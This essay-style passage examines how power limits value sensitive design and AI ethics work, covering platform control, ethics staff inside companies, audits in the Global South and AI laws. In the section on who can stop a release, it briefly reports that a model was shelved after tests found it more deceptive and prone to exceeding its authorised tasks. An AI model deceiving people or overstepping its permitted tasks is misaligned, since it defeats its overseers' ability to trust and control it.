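Value sensitive design (VSD) gives them little help with this. In a 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry admitted that VSD "has not yet explicitly addressed how to handle differences in power" among stakeholders. Power was already one of eight "grand challenges" for VSD that 41 researchers in the field had chosen at a week-long workshop in Leiden in 2016. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (2021), Friedman, Harbers and colleagues observe that many VSD projects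 had assumed that an organisation's policies or the law would support "doing the right thing". They list questions for future work, such as which theory of power to use, but don't answer them.

### Apple and its app developers

In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (2021), Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues study what happens to value sensitive design when many organisations build a technology together. They define power as the ability to get a design decision made even if others resist. One of their main examples is iOS, Apple's iPhone operating system.

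Some iPhone apps used to find people's locations without permission by reading the MAC addresses (hardware identifiers) of devices the phone was connected to and looking them up in public location databases. In 2017 Apple stopped apps from reading these addresses. This protected privacy but also broke apps that used the addresses to offer network services. Even if the makers of those apps had interviewed all their users and found that every one wanted the feature, it would have made no difference.

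Jacobs and colleagues identify four factors that affect how much a designer can do:

- Decentralisation is how widely people share control. Apple can change iOS alone, but nobody can do that on Ethereum, a blockchain that many independent computers maintain. After a hacker took about $55 million from an Ethereum fund, the core developers wrote an update that reversed the theft. It took effect because most of the people running the network installed it. A minority refused and kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic.
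- Position matters because decisions at the core of a system bind everyone who builds on it. Apple works at the core of iOS, and app developers work at the edge.
- Timing concerns when someone can use power. Apple can rule out a feature in advance through the design of its interfaces, or keep a finished app out of its store.
- The phase is the part of VSD that the power affects. Apple influences conceptual work by deciding what counts as privacy on an iPhone, and technical work by limiting the data an app can read.

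Central control can also help. In 2019, iOS 13 let users require an app to ask each time it wanted their location. An evaluator who persuades Apple to make a change like that can improve thousands of apps at once.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that meaningful VSD is "virtually non-viable" for developers at the edge of such a platform. This seems too pessimistic, because a developer can always collect less data than Apple permits, as they acknowledge. She can also decide whom to consult and whether to build the app at all. But she can't offer her users a kind of privacy that Apple's interfaces don't support.

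### A firm that rents its model

Suppose a firm with 12 employees sells a hiring screener that runs on a language model rented from a large AI company. Applicants have told the firm's evaluator that they don't want to lose marks for years spent caring for a parent. The firm rewrites the model's instructions and tests the screener on 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a caregiving gap. The average scores with and without the gap are now the same. Three months later the AI company replaces the model with a newer one and the penalty returns, but the firm will notice only if it repeats the test.

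| Factor | App developer and Apple | Screener firm and AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralisation | Apple alone controls iOS | Several AI companies compete, so the firm can switch |
| Position | The developer works at the edge | The firm works at the edge, where it writes instructions and chooses what the model reads |
| Timing | Apple can block a feature in advance or reject a finished app | The AI company can restrict what the model does in advance, or replace it after the firm has tested it |
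| Phase | Apple shapes the meaning of privacy and the data available | The AI company has already trained the model on its own idea of bias; the firm can interview applicants but can't retrain the model |

The firm has more freedom than an iPhone developer because it can change suppliers, or download an open-weight model and keep using the same version. Either option costs money and would require the firm to repeat all its tests.

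Each company also lacks information that the other has. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews research on "responsible AI" work, the industry's term for efforts to make AI fair, safe and accountable. It notes that the makers of a general model may never see data from its real users. Firms that build on the model may know little about how its makers designed it. If a rejected carer complains, the firm can blame the model and the AI company can blame the firm's instructions, and both may believe what they say.

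EU law may leave the smaller firm with much of the responsibility. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a business that repurposes another company's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, and hiring is a high-risk use. Jacobs and colleagues would tie a platform owner's duties to the control it exercises. On that principle, the firm would be responsible for using the model in hiring, and the AI company would be responsible for changing it without warning. Meanwhile, the firm could ask for a contract that guarantees notice of changes, access to the old model during retesting, and the right to publish its results, though a customer with 12 employees may not get one.

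### Inside the companies

Even at the company that controls the model, whoever receives an evaluator's report may have no power to act on it. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people working on ethics at Silicon Valley companies, including the staff responsible for it, whom they call "ethics owners". They found that the commitment to ethics risked being absorbed into three older ones: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. At a company that makes hiring software, these could mean trusting clever colleagues to notice any unfairness, treating it as a fault that code can fix, and fixing it only if customers will pay. None of these is a reason to ask rejected applicants what they think. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) adds that the industry is good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on the particular setting.

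Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Neither sample is representative, but both groups described much the same obstacles.

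Incentives were one obstacle. Companies reward staff for launching products and raising figures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting users' engagement. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness often asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, but there was usually no agreed answer.

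Ethics staff could recommend changes but also lacked the authority to require them. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only when a product was nearly finished. One director said he had never needed the fairness team because his company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company.

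The work carried no authority, so it depended on individual advocates. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on their initiatives alone and 11 did so outside their official duties. Their employers mostly reacted to pressure from the press or regulators, so some interviewees asked what would happen if ProPublica found out. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Such tactics rely on personal relationships, which companies disrupt whenever they rearrange their teams, as they did for the intern who had three bosses in three months.

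Advocates also take personal risks. One left his company because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. To show the danger for people from marginalised groups, many cited Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and whose departure from Google made headlines.

Ali and colleagues explain these findings with the sociological term "decoupling", meaning a gap between an organisation's policies, its daily practice and the results. A company might publish a fairness policy that nobody follows. It might also follow the policy and test every release for bias, but never change a product in response. An evaluator who checks only that the tests took place would miss the second kind of gap. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

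### What has changed since 2023

Conditions for responsible AI work in companies have improved in some respects. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for bias, and those who had were often improvising. From 2023 onwards, more participants described dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and documentation that counted towards their performance reviews. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry was taking ethics more seriously.

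Companies' priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put responsible AI work behind other AI development, and the problem is worse at startups. Companies consult users more than they used to, but usually after settling a product's main features, so users can report faults but have little say over what the product is for.

Better procedures don't help if staff think the procedures are for somebody else. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on meetings that researchers observed for part of 2023 at a technology organisation that wanted to adopt responsible AI throughout. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who resisted using them or saw no connection with their own work. The study covered a single organisation, so others may differ.

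Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, although its conclusions are not favorable to the industry. The limited evidence is a larger weakness. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies give good reason to believe that companies have more procedures than before, but not that job applicants or tenants are treated better as a result. Most of the studies also concern older predictive software, so their findings may not apply well to companies that develop large language models.

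### Who can stop a release

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that one of those companies, OpenAI, had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

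The decision probably cost OpenAI money, and it shows that internal evaluators can stop a major product when managers listen to them. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided what failure would mean. Its customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so its commercial interests supported its safety standards. The episode is weaker evidence of what a company would do about harm to people who aren't its customers, such as job applicants whom an employer's screener rejects.

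Outsiders have no comparable power. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across government databases. It couldn't get access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

Outsiders can still get results if they find an institution with the authority to act. In 2016 ProPublica's journalists reported that Facebook let advertisers discriminate in choosing who saw their ads. *Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts that Facebook kept saying it had solved the problem, while journalists and researchers kept finding new evidence that it had not. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook paid about $115,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, but it also had to remove the feature responsible and accept regular independent audits. The journalists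 supplied much of the evidence, but the company made these changes only after a government lawsuit.

### Audits in the Global South

Many countries have no such institution, and few people are looking for evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, searched for published external audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They counted fewer than 20 in ten years, or 10 to 15 by a strict definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

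The count depends heavily on definitions. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has assessed more than a dozen public systems and published summaries. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, has carried out 13 shorter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Counting each of those systems separately would take the total past 20, which would still be tiny compared with the number of systems in use.

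Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe four recurring faults and illustrate all of them with a model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The model is supposed to help officials find children whose rights are at risk.

- The target is a poor substitute for the real goal. The model predicts whether the authorities will separate a child from their family, because that was the easiest of five candidates to predict. Many children suffer serious abuse without the authorities ever stepping in.
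- The headline figure makes the model look better than it is. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that if one picks a separated child and another child at random, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold that officials actually use, it misses about one separated child in four.
- The model scores people unlike anyone in its training data. Its developers left out children aged 16 and 17 and those without information about their parents, but it scores them every month anyway.
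- Bias remains after developers remove the sensitive information. The model doesn't use indigenous status, yet indigenous children still get higher risk scores than others.

The second fault is worse than the missed cases suggest. The authorities separate about 3 in every 1,000 children from their families, and the model raises an alert for the highest-scoring 5%. Among 100,000 children, that means 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. If the model finds 73% of the 300, only 219 alerts are correct, and about 96% concern children who will stay with their families. An alert might do little harm if it brings a family extra support, but it could do a lot if it brings suspicion.

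Calling the faults "cross-cutting" goes beyond the paper's evidence, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard document all four only in the child-welfare model. Work elsewhere makes the claim more plausible, since the American hospital software also predicted the wrong thing and was biased even though it ignored race.

Eticas delivered its report on the model in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. Six years later, Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the model is still running. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published the full text of their audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. The audit found that the software most often underestimated the risk to younger women. Patients and doctors can therefore read about Robot Laura's faults, but the families in the other country may not know that an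 audit took place.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits can be done but are rare because nobody has to pay for them. Every evaluation in their record happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to fund it. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated money for AI in developing countries, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year, and as far as they know, none makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. They want funders to require independent evaluation, budget for it, and secure the right to publish the results before anyone knows them.

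They have an interest in this conclusion, since Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of auditors. Their evidence also shows that funding alone is not enough. The child-welfare audit had funding and unusually good access to data, but its findings stayed secret. They acknowledge that the state's ability to respond is often the hardest constraint, because a landslide warning is useless if nobody can carry it to the village. Funding with a guarantee of publication would probably produce many more audits, but a ministry would still need staff and a budget to act on them.

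### What the law requires

Some governments now make evaluation compulsory. The table compares three laws that take different approaches.

| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | Who assesses the system | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rights assessments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Identify the people at risk and plan for harm before first use | The organisation that uses the system | December 2027 |
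| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools covered by the law | Publish results on race and sex every year | An independent auditor | 2023 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Undergo an audit every year | An independent auditor | 2028 |

The fundamental-rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act comes closest to the methods in this reference. Under the text adopted in 2024, an organisation must describe how it will use a high-risk system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and how people can complain. The organisation must then notify a regulator. A welfare office could meet all of these requirements without speaking to any applicants. The Act's non-binding preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Individuals can complain to a regulator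 or ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but by then the system is already in use.

A private employer with a hiring screener is usually exempt from this assessment, even though hiring counts as high-risk. The requirement has also been delayed for everyone else. Mills reports that the EU has moved the deadline for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act will take full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law's demands on high-risk systems are excessive. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes largely cosmetic and says that the EU has only given itself more time. Businesses may welcome the delay, but applicants will go without the new protections for another year.

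Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) studied New York's law in *Null Compliance*. They had 155 students check 391 employers, and found audits from only 18 (4.6%). Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as fewer than 5% of the employers the law covers, but Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many it covered. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law, decided that it didn't apply, or used no such software.

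The published audits may also reveal little. They compare groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most successful group. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose an employer uses one screener for two jobs:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 210 of 300 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.86 |
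| Technician | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Both jobs | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.91 |

An auditor who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that the screener slightly favoured women, even though a woman applying to be a technician had less than half the chance a man had. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so an applicant who suspects discrimination on either ground will learn nothing from the audit.

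Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the companies that make the most powerful AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Those audits could give outsiders a better view of a company like OpenAI. They won't cover the businesses a rejected applicant would want to question, which are the small firm that sells the hiring screener and the employer that uses it.

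### Cover or partial reform

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their concern for ethics to protect their reputations and head off regulation. This resembles the charge that participation serves as cover, but it applies to whole departments. American employment law offers some support for it. Deng and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how companies responded to vaguely worded discrimination laws by setting up personnel offices and formal procedures. Courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had not changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that responsible AI may be following the same pattern. For example, if a carer sued a screener company, the company could produce three years of bias audits, none of which looked at gaps in employment.

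Guillaud also worries that auditing, which has become the main way of regulating AI, could become the only way and grow less effective through overuse. An employer that must commission an audit every year will look for a cheap auditor with a standard form, and a regulator with a thousand reports to read may check only that they were submitted.

Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation. Their interviewees did get products changed, though inconsistently, and many of their colleagues wanted to help. A company can have a cynical publicity department and a sincere fairness team at the same time. The team's work can also help people whatever the company's motives. If the team removes the penalty for employment gaps, carers get more interviews, even if the company advertises the change.

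Partial reform also helps because the formal jobs and procedures it creates can outlast the person who fought for them. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation, even before anyone enforces it, helps staff get money and attention for responsible AI. A fairness team can use a future law to argue for better tests now, and a regulator can more easily inspect a company that already keeps records.

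The critics could reply that small improvements make larger ones less likely, because legislators who see a fairness team may decide that a law is unnecessary. That is possible, but the field studies can't settle it. They describe what staff experience inside companies, and none compares the laws later passed in places where companies have fairness teams with those passed where they don't.

Judging a particular programme is easier than deciding whether all of them are a sham. An evaluator could apply the power test to the ethics team by asking who can delay a launch, who can publish an unfavourable result, and whether an outside complaint can start a review. A team with none of these powers may still do useful work, but the company shouldn't cite its existence as evidence that a product is fair. Companies could address much of the suspicion by publishing which releases their reviewers delayed,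 changed or stopped, and why.
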